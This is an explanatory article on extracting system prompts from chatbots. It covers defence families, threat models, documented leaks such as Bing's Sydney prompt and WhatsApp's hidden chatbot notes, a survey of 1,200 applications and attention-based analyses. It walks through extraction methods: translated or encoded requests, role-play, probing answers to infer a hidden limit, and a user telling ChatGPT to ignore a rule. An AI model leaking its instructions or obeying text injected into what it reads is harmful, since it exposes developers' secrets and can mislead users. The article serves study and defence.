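# Why system-prompt defences are easily bypassed, and the cost of keeping them up to date

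## System prompts, secrecy and the defences in use

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer writes for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It sets the model's role, the subjects it should keep to and the form of its answers. In newer products it also lists the outside tools the model may call. The service places this text before the user's message each time the model runs, and users normally never see it. Many developers add a secrecy instruction, which tells the model not to reveal the system prompt. Getting the model to reveal it anyway is called prompt extraction or, in some papers, prompt leaking.

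Northmoor Trains, an invented rail company, runs its help chatbot on a model rented from a large AI firm. The system prompt gives the chatbot a name and a friendly manner, explains how to look up timetables, and allows refunds of up to £80 without proof of delay. Its last line forbids the chatbot to disclose any of this.

### How the prompt reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in one sequence of tokens, computes which token is likely to come next, appends it and repeats. So before the chatbot can answer a passenger, Northmoor's software must join the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message into one sequence. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, wrote this as *f*(*q*) = LM(*p*, *q*), where *p* is the secret prompt, *q* is the user's query and *f* is the service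 the public uses. The user controls only *q*, but the model uses both *p* and *q* to generate every word of the answer.

Some models have special tokens around the system prompt, which they can use to distinguish the developer's text from the user's. Others, such as the original GPT-3, ran the two together. The tokens indicate who wrote what, but they don't enforce any restrictions. In a bank's database, a program checks the customer's permissions before it fetches a record, so a refused request never reaches the record. A chatbot, by contrast, has the confidential text loaded before the question arrives, because it needs that text to answer. A secrecy instruction adds a few tokens to the sequence but leaves the confidential text in it.

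### What developers want to hide

The most common worry is copying. Many products run on a model that anyone can rent or download, so the prompt may be the most valuable thing the developer has made, and Zhang and colleagues pointed out that anyone who has it can more or less reproduce the product. People were already trading prompts on marketplaces in 2023. *PSM* (2025), a paper on defending prompts, says that extraction has direct economic incentives now that companies sell such applications widely. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) puts the cost of replicating a service from its stolen prompt at close to zero, and notes that the thief also gets the service's security design.

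Some prompts also contain information that should never have been there. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,200 applications for *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* and found a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the access key to a mapping service. Anyone who extracted that prompt could have run up usage on the developer's account.

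A system prompt can also contain rules that are useful to an attacker. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the software-security non-profit OWASP's list of common weaknesses, gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt states the daily transaction limit and the maximum loan. An attacker who learns these figures knows which limits to target. At Northmoor the figure is £80, and a dishonest passenger who learns it can file many claims for £79.

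OWASP nevertheless argues that the prompt is not a secret worth guarding. In its view, the harm comes from storing credentials in the prompt or letting the model decide who may do what, and disclosure only reveals the mistake. It adds that an attacker can work out many of the rules by using the product and watching how it responds. Researchers have automated a version of this, sometimes called prompt stealing. One program, output2prompt, reconstructs a system prompt from a model's answers to a set of fixed questions. On 3 August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list that widens the entry to "hidden context exposure". According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, hidden context now includes tool descriptions and the policy text that a service supplies to the model.

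This is convincing for passwords and permissions, which a developer can move out of the prompt. It helps less if a company fears copying, because the wording that makes its product good has to reach the model in some form.

### The attacker

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. In Yang and colleagues' threat model, which is typical, the attacker is an outsider who uses the public interface and knows neither the system prompt nor the model's internal workings. The attacker can send unlimited messages and read each answer before trying again.

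Zhang and colleagues were stricter and allowed about 100 queries per target, because services charge for use and limit its rate. The cap made little practical difference, since their whole attack cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4, then a leading model. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), Nayan, Ji and colleagues let the attacker revise each message based on earlier answers and refusals, and hide attempts among innocent questions. They exclude attackers who spread their attempts over several accounts. Opening a second account is often easy, so this limits any defence that watches a user's history.

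The attacker can demand the hidden text outright, use role-play, ask for the answer in translation or in code, or hold a long conversation in which no single question looks suspicious.

An attacker also has to know whether the extracted prompt is genuine, since a language model can invent a plausible prompt as readily as it can repeat the real one. Zhang and colleagues judged a text probably genuine if many differently worded attempts produced it. Researchers who have the true prompt can measure success directly. Zhang and colleagues counted an exact match when every sentence of the prompt appeared in the attacker's guess, and an approximate match when the longest sequence of tokens shared in the same order, gaps allowed, covered at least 90% of the prompt. Nayan and colleagues also count a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a prompt that the attacker pieces together from several answers.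 The same defence can therefore look much better under one definition of success than under another.

### Six families of defence

A developer can act on the text of the prompt, on the user's message, on the model itself or on the answer.

The easiest defence is an instruction to keep the system prompt secret. Northmoor tells the chatbot never to disclose its instructions and to answer any request for them with a set apology. *PSM* describes a version that takes more work, in which an automated search repeatedly rewrites a protective passage and tests each draft on the model for leaks and for the quality of ordinary answers.

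A developer can also repeat or reorder the instructions. Northmoor might state the secrecy rule at the top and again after the passenger's message, so that the developer's instruction comes last. Researchers call this a sandwich defence. Related tricks include padding the prompt with meaningless text and planting a fake prompt for the attacker to find.

An input filter checks each message before the model processes it and blocks suspicious ones. Northmoor's filter could be a list of forbidden phrases, or a small model trained on past attacks that gives each message a risk score. AdvGuard, built by Nayan and colleagues, also links similar messages within a session, so several mild questions about "guidelines" and their "precise wording" can trigger a block even if no single question would.

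An output filter checks the reply instead. Northmoor's might withhold any reply that shares ten consecutive words with the system prompt. The obvious way round this is to ask for the reply in Finnish or Japanese. Zhang and colleagues did much the same with several commercial chatbots.

A model's maker can train it to rank the system prompt above a user's requests. The maker continues the model's training on conversations in which the two conflict, and rewards answers that side with the system prompt. Northmoor probably can't do this to a model it rents, but it can choose one whose maker has. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, counts retraining of this general kind among the most common approaches. Retraining adds little to the cost of running the model, but every model needs its own round of training. OWASP warns that training a model not to reveal its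 prompt doesn't guarantee that it never will.

The last family of defences uses a soft prompt. A model converts every token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of these vectors, learned directly through training instead of converted from text. This training leaves the model's weights unchanged. Northmoor's supplier could replace the readable prompt with vectors tuned until the chatbot handles refunds as before, which would leave no sentences for an attacker to extract. Yang and colleagues keep the readable text and insert the soft prompt just after the secrecy instruction, to strengthen that instruction's effect on the answer. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a company renting the model over the internet usually lacks.

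### Static defences, updated defences and how to score them

Any of these defences can be static, meaning the developer leaves it unchanged after deployment, or updated, meaning the developer revises or retrains it as new attacks appear. Northmoor's list of forbidden phrases is static if the company never changes it after deployment, and updated if an employee adds to it every week, which creates a recurring cost.

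Tests also differ in whether the attacks change in response to the defence. With a fixed attack list, the tester chooses the attack texts in advance and doesn't change them. With an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack after studying the defence's design or its responses. The passenger who guesses that a filter is looking for English phrases, and so asks Northmoor's chatbot to answer in Finnish, is adapting. A good score on a fixed list is evidence about the attacks on that list, and perhaps about similar ones.

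The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack reaches its goal. It matters a great deal which of the two a paper reports. Suppose that 5% of attempts get past Northmoor's defences. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts then has about a 92% chance of at least one success, and one may be all he needs. Real attempts are not fully independent, because fifty copies of one message may all fail for the same reason, but an adapting attacker varies his messages to avoid that.

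Filters have two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks it lets through. (Papers often give recall, the share of attacks caught, which is one minus the false negative rate.) If Northmoor receives 10,000 harmless messages and 20 attacks a day, a filter with a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 5% stops 19 attacks and blocks 200 harmless messages from passengers. Tightening the filter to catch the twentieth attack will generally block more harmless messages, so a low false negative rate means little unless the false positive rate is also known.

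Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, argued in 1883 that a military cipher must stay secure even if the system falls into enemy hands. Cryptographers use a general form of this rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, to judge defences. A defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design, and only the key, a small secret that the owner can easily replace, needs to stay hidden.

Northmoor's secrecy instruction does badly by this standard. It is part of the text it protects, so one successful extraction reveals both the secret and the wording of its defence, and there is no key to change afterwards. The phrase list fails too, because a passenger who has seen it will avoid the phrases. A refund server that rejects every claim above £80 without proof meets the standard, because a passenger who knows the rule still can't get the money without proof. OWASP's 2026 edition, as quoted in Invicti's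 *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), likewise advises developers to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

### Extraction, jailbreaks and other prompt injection

Prompt extraction has two close relatives, and much of the research on attackers who adapt concerns those rather than extraction itself.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker starts with a harmful request that the model would refuse, transforms it into other text, and succeeds if a judge finds that the answer fulfils the original request. A passenger who got the Northmoor chatbot to explain how to build a weapon would have jailbroken it, even though the passenger would have learned nothing about refunds.

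Prompt injection is input text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The attacker is often someone other than the user, and the user can be the victim. For example, someone could plant an instruction in a web page about engineering works, so that a chatbot reading the page to answer a passenger's question sends the passenger's booking details to a stranger.

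Yang and colleagues regard extraction as a form of direct prompt injection in which the user is the attacker. Nayan and colleagues treat the three as distinct goals, noting that the techniques overlap but that success at one goal doesn't establish success at another. The disagreement is mostly about labels, but evidence supports the warning about results. DataSentinel, a detector made for prompt injection, caught only 38.3% of the extraction attempts that Yang and colleagues gave it. They attribute this to the wording, because many extraction attempts contain no rival command and look like an ordinary request to repeat something.

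All three attacks exploit a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in one sequence, and developers use similar filters against them. Attackers who can search their way past a type of filter to jailbreak a model can therefore probably do the same to extract a system prompt. The percentages measured for one attack are less likely to carry over to another. An output filter against extraction has an advantage over a jailbreak filter, because the developer has the exact text it must block. But a model's maker can train it for months to refuse requests about weapons, whereas Northmoor's refund rules are new to the model when Northmoor writes them, and nothing in their wording marks them as dangerous to repeat.

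## Leaks observed in deployed products

People have been getting commercial chatbots to print their system prompts since the winter of 2022–23, and many have posted the results online. These posts are the oldest evidence that secrecy instructions fail, but they don't show how often. In a survey published in 2026, Yang and colleagues attacked 1,200 applications on six platforms and got 1,064 of them to leak. Earlier studies had covered a few hundred applications at most, each on a single platform.

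### Incidents from 2023 to 2026

The best-known early case is Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. In February 2023, users got it to print its instructions, which opened with its codename, Sydney, and a few lines later included an instruction not to disclose that name. The prompt of GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, also leaked. It included an instruction to decline any question about its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". If the leaked texts are genuine, both developers gave their models secrecy instructions that failed at least once. Researchers later extracted the prompts of Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude 3 in more systematic tests.

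In April 2023 David An, a software developer and mathematics student at the University of Illinois, used a simple prompt injection to make Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, reveal the instructions Snap had used to adapt OpenAI's general-purpose model (Fortune, 2023). The instructions would have been of little use to a competitor, but they showed users that the chatbot had access to their city and had been told not to mention their location unless it was relevant, for example when they asked for a nearby restaurant.

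In mid-2024, a Reddit user called F0XMaster greeted ChatGPT and received its system prompt in reply. OpenAI stopped the greeting from working, but F0XMaster then found that a plain request for the instructions still produced them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just (accidentally) shared all of its secret rules* reports trying this request and getting what appeared to be the same text. The fix had left the prompt in front of the model, so a different input could still bring it out.

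Users also exploited the leaked rules. One rule limited ChatGPT to a single image per request, and a user who had read it told the model to ignore the limit. According to TechRadar, ChatGPT then produced several images. The stakes were low, but OWASP describes the same harm in its bank chatbot example.

In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison extracted the prompt behind ChatGPT's study mode, a setting for students, and remarked that OpenAI mostly didn't seem to prevent such extraction any more. Later leaks of OpenAI's own prompts are weak evidence about defences, because the company may not have been trying very hard to keep them secret.

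By 2026 Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist who describes himself as a random guy from Iceland who likes playing with AI, had collected system prompts from most of the popular chatbots. In May 2026 the Washington Post published an article by Kevin Schaul on chatbots' hidden rules (RC Trust, *Understanding the secret commands behind AI*, 2026). According to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), a Greek summary of the Post's reporting, the prompts Johnson extracted run from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot.

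Much of this text sets the chatbot's personality or applies company policy, and some of it is a quick fix for a problem. OpenAI's programming tool Codex had a rule against mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added it after users noticed that ChatGPT mentioned goblins unusually often. After Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic rants in July 2025, xAI deleted an instruction not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. Editing a prompt is much faster and cheaper than retraining a model, as in.gr notes.

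Frequent edits also make extracted prompts go out of date, so Johnson keeps the texts in a public repository whose history records each change. An essay published by O'Reilly recommends using that history to follow how companies revise their prompts. Rewriting a prompt after a leak therefore gives a company little lasting secrecy if someone like Johnson extracts the new version.

### The WhatsApp leak

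In October 2026, some of WhatsApp's chatbot rules became public without anyone tricking a chatbot. Dan Saltman, founder of the privacy company Redact, found them in the source of WhatsApp's public help pages, which browsers receive in full but display only in part. Saltman (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that his team noticed the hidden text on 8 October, then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

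Most of the blocks were harmless. One exception covered users who wanted to delete an account but had lost their phone or number. The chatbot was to explain the waiting period before automatic deletion and not to recommend contacting any data protection authority. Another exception applied when a user mentioned a lawyer or a court. In that case, the chatbot was not to cite privacy law, even if the user had brought it up. WhatsApp's published privacy policy for Europe, however, describes users' right to complain to a regulator and cites the law that grants it.

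WhatsApp told Wired that the text was instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had put it in the pages. Its spokesman, Joshua Breckman, said the company wanted the chatbot to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. The text was still there on the evening of 15 October and was gone by the early hours of 18 October, though copies in the Internet Archive still contain it. According to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), Breckman didn't say how long the instructions had been exposed or whether other companies' chatbots had read them.

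If another company's chatbot opened the account-deletion page to help a user, it would have received WhatsApp's instruction not to mention regulators, much as it would receive one planted by an attacker, and it may have followed it. In effect, WhatsApp may have carried out a prompt injection by accident.

The instructions were attached to individual help articles, and the code label around them contained "LLMInclude", so the support chatbot probably received them along with whichever article it looked up. If so, they were part of what OWASP's 2026 edition calls hidden context, but may not have been part of a system prompt in the narrow sense.

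None of the six families of defence would have prevented this leak, because the web server exposed the text without involving the model. Northmoor would have the same problem if it stored its refund rules in the file it uses to build its public help page. The remedy is ordinary care with web publishing. Once WhatsApp had found the bug, it could remove every block at the same time.

### What the incidents leave uncertain

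WhatsApp's confirmation makes this leak unusually well documented. The hidden text also came from WhatsApp's own pages, so no model could have made it up. For most published prompts, the only evidence is the model's own output.

In its coverage of the 2024 ChatGPT episode, TechRadar describes both the system prompt and an answer in which ChatGPT said that it had several numbered personalities and was currently using version 2. ChatGPT then suggested what versions 3 and 4 might be like. A reader can't tell from the wording alone where the model stopped repeating its instructions and started guessing.

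Willison tried a few approaches on the study mode, got the same text from each, and concluded that he probably had the real prompt. Zhang and colleagues used the same reasoning. Matching results are fairly good evidence that the model did not invent the text, because a model making up a long text will usually make up a different one next time. They are no evidence against a fake prompt that a developer planted for attackers to find, since that would also come out the same every time.

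Even when an extraction is genuine, the published wording may not be exactly what the model received. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) mentions that after Johnson published Claude's prompt in 2025, he posted a new version that he had cleaned up to make it more readable.

Researchers can measure how well extraction works by trying it on known prompts. Zhang and colleagues, among others, have run such tests, though the blog post *ChatGPT prompt speculations* says its author knew of no careful study of this kind, only much speculation about closed models. Some companies also publish their prompts, so anyone can compare an extracted text with the official one.

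The incidents also can't show how often the defences fail, because people who try to extract a prompt and get only refusals have nothing to post. Ten published leaks could come from twelve attempts or twelve thousand. To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose the targets before they know which will leak, then count the ones that don't as well.

### The survey of 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues chose 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. On the GPT Store and Poe, an application consists mostly of its hidden prompt. The other four also let developers connect tools and set up workflows. The team balanced each sample by popularity, function and category. The published results label the platforms only as A to F, so readers can't tell which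 one did best.

The attack texts came from public collections maintained by security enthusiasts. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, a program sent each query to each application ten times and logged the replies. The list of attacks was fixed, and anyone at the six platforms could have read the same collections and prepared for them.

The researchers couldn't look up the true prompts, so they asked developers who had given contact details to confirm that the text was the system prompt. Otherwise, the same query had to produce text with consistent meaning in at least seven of ten runs. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and the application counted as leaking only if both agreed.

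By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 88.7%. Platform D had the fewest leaks, 162 out of 200 applications (81.0%), and platform F had the most, 187 (93.5%). The other four had between 170 and 186. The platforms use different models and host different kinds of application, so a weakness in one company's product can't explain the result.

The count could be too low. The seven-in-ten rule excludes a query that extracts the prompt three times in ten, but an attacker who repeated that query ten times would have about a 97% chance of getting the prompt at least once if the attempts were independent. The researchers also didn't adapt their queries to each target, as a determined attacker would.

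The figure could also be too high, because consistent text isn't always genuine. The team contacted 368 developers directly. Even if each had one leaking application and confirmed the leak, 696 of the 1,064 cases, about two-thirds, would still depend on consistency and the reviewers' judgement. Some of those could be planted fakes or text that the model invented and happened to repeat. Such errors seem unlikely to account for most of them, since a reviewer would expect a real prompt to match what the application does, but the survey gives no error rate for the procedure.

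The results also apply specifically to applications that developers built on hosting platforms, where the platform determines which model and filters are available. A company like Northmoor, which runs its own software around a rented model, can add its own filters and might do better or worse.

### What the 52% proves

About 52% of the leaking applications had a secrecy instruction in their prompt, and some of these prompts were described in their own text as sensitive or confidential. The 52% is a share of the leaking applications, so it isn't the rate at which secrecy instructions fail, which is a share of all applications with an instruction.

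The researchers could read a prompt only if it leaked, so they don't know how many of the 136 applications that did not leak had a secrecy instruction. About 553 of the 1,064 leaking applications (52%) had one. Even if all 136 others did too, 553 of the 689 applications with an instruction would have leaked, so the instruction's failure rate was at least 80%.

The survey can't measure how much the instruction helped, because any comparison of applications with and without it depends entirely on the 136 unseen prompts. About 511 leaking applications had no instruction.

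| Unseen prompts assumed to have a secrecy instruction | Leak rate with an instruction | Leak rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| All 136 | 553 of 689 (80%) | 511 of 511 (100%) |
| 71, or 52% as among the leaking applications | 553 of 624 (89%) | 511 of 576 (89%) |
| None | 553 of 553 (100%) | 511 of 647 (79%) |

In the top row, the instruction protects one application in five. In the middle row it makes no difference, and in the bottom row applications with the instruction leaked more often than those without it. The survey does not rule out the bottom row, though it may seem far-fetched.

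Seeing all 1,200 prompts wouldn't fully settle the matter either, because developers who ask for secrecy may differ from those who don't. They may, for example, write longer prompts or choose a different platform. A fair test requires a laboratory, where the same prompt can be run with and without the instruction, on the same model and against the same attacks.

The 80% lower limit assumes that the leaks are real. If a tenth of the 1,064 were fake or invented, and 52% of the remaining 958 had a secrecy instruction, the same calculation would give 498 leaks among at most 740 applications with an instruction, or at least 67%. Even then, most of the applications with a secrecy instruction would have leaked to someone using attack texts from the internet.

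### What the leaked prompts contained

Every leaked prompt revealed the application's tasks and operating rules. According to Yang and colleagues, this is enough for an attacker to reconstruct or clone what the application does.

More damaging material was much rarer. About 5.1% of the leaking applications revealed workflow details, such as tool names and the inputs the tools accept, and 4.7% revealed content from a knowledge base, including private documents. Another 2.9% leaked the developer's personal details, in some cases a home address. Access secrets, such as keys and private server addresses, appeared in 1.6%, or about 17 applications.

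The rarest category, at 0.8%, may be the most useful to other attackers. These prompts, mainly on platform A, contained the rules the underlying model was supposed to use to recognise and refuse jailbreaks and prompt injections. Someone who has read those rules can write an attack that avoids them. A leak from one small application could therefore weaken a defence that many others share.

Reported vulnerabilities show how an attacker can use a leaked prompt to reach other data. Yang and colleagues cite Windsurf, a programming assistant whose prompt revealed information that an attacker could use to exploit a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files. They also cite a flaw recorded in 2024 that let crafted messages make an email assistant reveal its prompt and bypass its controls. In both products, the serious damage depended on a second weakness, which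 supports OWASP's view that developers should put security controls outside the prompt.

### How vendors and developers responded

All six platforms acknowledged the reports that Yang and colleagues sent them before publication. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks medium-severity vulnerabilities and recognised them under their bug bounty programmes. The other four recognised the risk but assigned no severity.

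OpenAI's public bounty policy justifies treating such problems differently on the grounds that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This fits what happened in 2024, when OpenAI blocked the greeting but a plain request still worked. WhatsApp, by contrast, did have a discrete bug and removed all the hidden text within days. If prompts leak because of how a model divides its attention between the secrecy instruction and the attacker's request, as Yang and colleagues argue, blocking one wording at a time will not remove the cause.

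Many of the developers who replied were surprised because they had assumed that users couldn't get at the system prompt. Some then took personal information out of their prompts or revoked exposed credentials, and the developer of the travel planner invalidated the mapping key that the survey had found. These repairs limit what the next leak can reveal, and developers can make them without waiting for the platform. When Yang and colleagues published, they were still waiting to hear from the platforms about any fixes.

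## Why an instruction to keep a secret fails inside the model

The survey by Yang and colleagues found that most applications with a secrecy instruction leaked anyway, but it couldn't show why. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Some are based on simple logic and others on measurements of a few small models, so they deserve different amounts of trust.

### One channel for the rule and the attack

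The model reads the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence, so the secrecy instruction and the attack reach it in the same way. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) expresses the probability of a reply in terms of both texts together, and the formula gives neither priority. Any preference a model has for the developer's instructions comes from its training.

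Developers train chat models to follow instructions. "Keep this text secret" and "repeat this text" are both instructions, so training pushes the model to follow each of them, even though they conflict.

An attack can work even on a model with no such training. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried 20 attack texts on two versions of Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. The base version had only learned to continue text, but the best attack text got it to reproduce 36.5% of the hidden prompts exactly, probably because documents often repeat earlier text. The chat version, which was also instructed not to reveal the prompt, reproduced none exactly. Because the versions differed in both training and instructions, the test can't show which caused the different results.

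Das and colleagues' results also vary widely between models. They ran three attacks on five models, the newest from early 2025. With a secrecy instruction in place, the attack success rate was 0% on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but between 65% and 75% on Google's Gemma-2. The exact values need some caution, because in every case with the instruction the paper gives an identical figure for all three attacks, which is odd. All five models read rules and requests in one sequence, which explains why a secrecy instruction can fail, but not why it stops a given attack on one model and not on another.

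### A secret the chatbot has to use

Northmoor tells its chatbot never to disclose its instructions. A passenger could ask for them in Welsh or in Morse code, ask how they compare with another rail company's rules, or ask which rule led the chatbot to turn down a claim. The model has to work out whether answering each of these would count as disclosure, and Northmoor's one-sentence instruction gives it little help.

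A developer can close part of this gap. Yang and colleagues tested their own defence, AREA, by asking a model for its prompt in encoded forms, and the answers scored the minimum on a ten-point leakage scale. So a model can treat an encoded copy as a disclosure. Paraphrases were harder to stop. When a program revised its attacks on AREA over many rounds, the worst leaks were mostly paraphrases and general restatements of the prompt.

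No wording can keep the rules completely secret, because the chatbot has to apply them when it answers passengers. Suppose a passenger wants to know the largest refund that Northmoor pays without proof of delay, and guesses that it is a whole number of pounds below £256. The passenger asks whether a £128 claim needs proof, and the chatbot says yes. A £64 claim doesn't, a £96 claim does and an £80 claim doesn't. The passenger then asks about £88, £84, £82 and £81, and the chatbot says that each needs proof. After eight ordinary questions the passenger knows that the limit is £80, although the chatbot has never quoted its instructions.

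Northmoor could tell the chatbot not to answer such questions, but passengers with honest claims need to know whether to find proof. Even if the chatbot refuses, a passenger can learn the rule by submitting claims and seeing which succeed.

This explanation follows from the rule's purpose, so it needs no experiment, but it covers only the parts of a prompt that affect the answers. The mapping key in the travel planner's prompt was a random string, and questions about holiday routes would reveal it only if the model printed it. The secrecy instruction could in principle protect a secret like that, so to explain why it fails, we have to look at how the model processes the text.

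### What the attention measurements found

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the technical term for the calculation a model uses to combine information from different tokens.

At each layer, the model represents every token by a list of numbers called a hidden state, *hᵢ*. It multiplies this by a learned matrix to get a second list, the key: *kᵢ* = *W_K hᵢ*. The position from which the model will produce its next token has a list of its own, the query *q*. The model compares the query with each key by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, then divides by the square root of the key's length, *d_k*. The result is a score called a logit:

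ℓᵢ = *q* · *kᵢ* / √*d_k*

A function called softmax converts the logits into attention weights that are all positive and add up to 1:

aᵢ = e^ℓᵢ / Σⱼ e^ℓⱼ

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then uses these weights to average information from all the tokens, so a token with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing at that step. Because the weights have a fixed total, extra weight on the attack leaves less for the other tokens. A model repeats this calculation many times in parallel and over many layers.

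To compare the secrecy instruction with the attack, Yang and colleagues defined the Defense Attention Ratio:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention that the output tokens give to each token of the secrecy instruction, and A_adv is the same average for the attack. If A_def is 0.002 and A_adv is 0.006, the ratio A_def / (A_def + A_adv) is 0.25. Equal attention gives 0.5. The researchers measured attention in the model's last layer unless they state otherwise.

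The experiment combined 10 system prompts, 200 attacks and 100 secrecy instructions, which made 200,000 test cases for each of three small open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct). GPT-4.1 compared each output with the true prompt and judged whether the attack had succeeded.

On all three models, successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones. The researchers call this attention drift. The imbalance was already present at the first output token, although the name suggests a gradual shift. In one successful attack on Llama-2, the secrecy instruction received almost no attention, while in a failed one the two texts shared attention more evenly.

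A second check covered only the tokens that received the most attention when the model produced its first output token, with cutoffs from the top one to the top nine. Attack tokens made up a larger share of these in successful attacks than in failed ones. The difference was clearest on Llama-2 and varied on the other models.

The researchers then traced where the imbalance arises. For each stage of the calculation they computed

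Δ = (X_adv − X_def) / (X_adv + X_def)

where X is the average size of the quantity at that stage for the attack tokens or the instruction tokens. Zero means no difference, and positive values favour the attack. At the hidden states, Δ was close to zero. It was slightly positive at the keys and clearly positive at the logits, and it rose sharply after softmax. Their interpretation is that the query reflects what the model is about to answer, so it matches the words of the current request better than it matches an earlier rule, and softmax then magnifies the difference.

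### Why the average logits explain so little

Yang and colleagues support this with a formula. Most logits are negative, and softmax gives very negative ones almost no weight. If the negative logits are negligible, the total attention on the attack (*P_A*) compared with the total on the secrecy instruction (*P_D*) is roughly

P_A / P_D ≈ e^(μ_A − μ_D) × (|A| ρ_A) / (|D| ρ_D)

Here μ is the mean of the non-negative logits in each text, ρ is the fraction of its tokens with non-negative logits, and |A| and |D| are the numbers of tokens in the attack and the instruction. The Defense Attention Ratio leaves out |A| and |D| to measure the advantage per token.

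The researchers published these averages for successful attacks. On Llama-2, 1.537% of attack tokens and 1.388% of instruction tokens had non-negative logits, with means of 0.335 and 0.242. The ratio of the fractions is 1.11, and e^0.093 is 1.10, so each attack token has an advantage of about 1.22. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model | Ratio of token fractions | Exponential of the difference in mean logits | Attack's advantage per token | Defense Attention Ratio this implies |
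|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.49 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 0.38 |

These advantages are modest. An exponential greatly magnifies large differences but has very little effect on a difference of 0.09. On Llama-2, the averages predict a ratio of 0.45, close to an even split, so they can't explain a case where the secrecy instruction gets almost no attention.

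A few tokens with very high logits may account for the missing part. Twenty tokens with logits of 0.3 contribute a total of about 27 before softmax divides by the sum. If nineteen have a logit of 0 and one has a logit of 6, the mean is still 0.3 but the total is about 422. The paper's derivation allows for this. It uses the mean of the non-negative logits to set a lower bound on their contribution and the largest possible logit to set an upper bound, then takes the lower bound as the estimate. A few attack words could therefore receive most of the attention without changing the published averages much, so those averages can't show whether this happens.

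The negative logits may also matter more than the formula assumes. Only about 1.5% of the attack tokens on Llama-2 had non-negative logits. The paper's bound guarantees that the rest contribute less than a tenth as much as the others only if all their logits are below about −6, and the paper doesn't give their values. Zero is an arbitrary dividing line, because adding the same number to every logit can change which ones are non-negative without changing the attention weights.

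The attack's length could matter too. If an attack has three times as many tokens as the secrecy instruction, its total advantage on Llama-2 rises from 1.22 to about 3.7. The Defense Attention Ratio doesn't reflect this because it averages over tokens.

### Whether low attention causes the leak

The attention pattern could be an effect of the leak rather than its cause. By the last layer, the model has done most of the calculation that determines its next token. If earlier layers have already moved it towards a refusal, the last layer may attend to the secrecy instruction to word the apology. The successful and failed attacks also used different texts, and whatever made an attack persuasive could also have lowered the ratio.

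The best evidence that attention plays a causal role comes from AREA, which adds a soft prompt trained partly to draw attention back to the secrecy instruction. When Yang and colleagues left that part out of the training, Llama-3.1-8B leaked more, and sometimes refused at first but followed the attack later in the same reply. A randomly chosen soft prompt gave almost no protection. Attention therefore probably matters, but leaving out the training on refusals weakened the defence slightly more, and a trained soft prompt can change much more in the model than attention. A more convincing test would be to keep the text and the model fixed, change only the attention weights on the secrecy instruction, and see whether the leak stops.

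So far, the link between low attention and leaks is well documented on three small models. The proposed mechanism is plausible but incomplete, and it may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots in 2026.

### Working out the prompt from ordinary answers

The passenger used eight questions to recover one number. Researchers have trained programs to recover whole prompts by similar inference, a method they call language model inversion.

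Morris and colleagues began by examining the probabilities a model gives to every possible next token. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the probabilities. Far from the changed word, the probabilities of likely tokens barely changed, but those of unlikely tokens still differed slightly. The probabilities contain traces of text that the model read much earlier in the passage.

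The team then trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from these probabilities, using more than 2 million example prompts. This second model recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly from Llama-2 7B and 23% from the chat version, where the attack texts had recovered none. The method did not involve requesting the prompt, so there was no request for the model to refuse.

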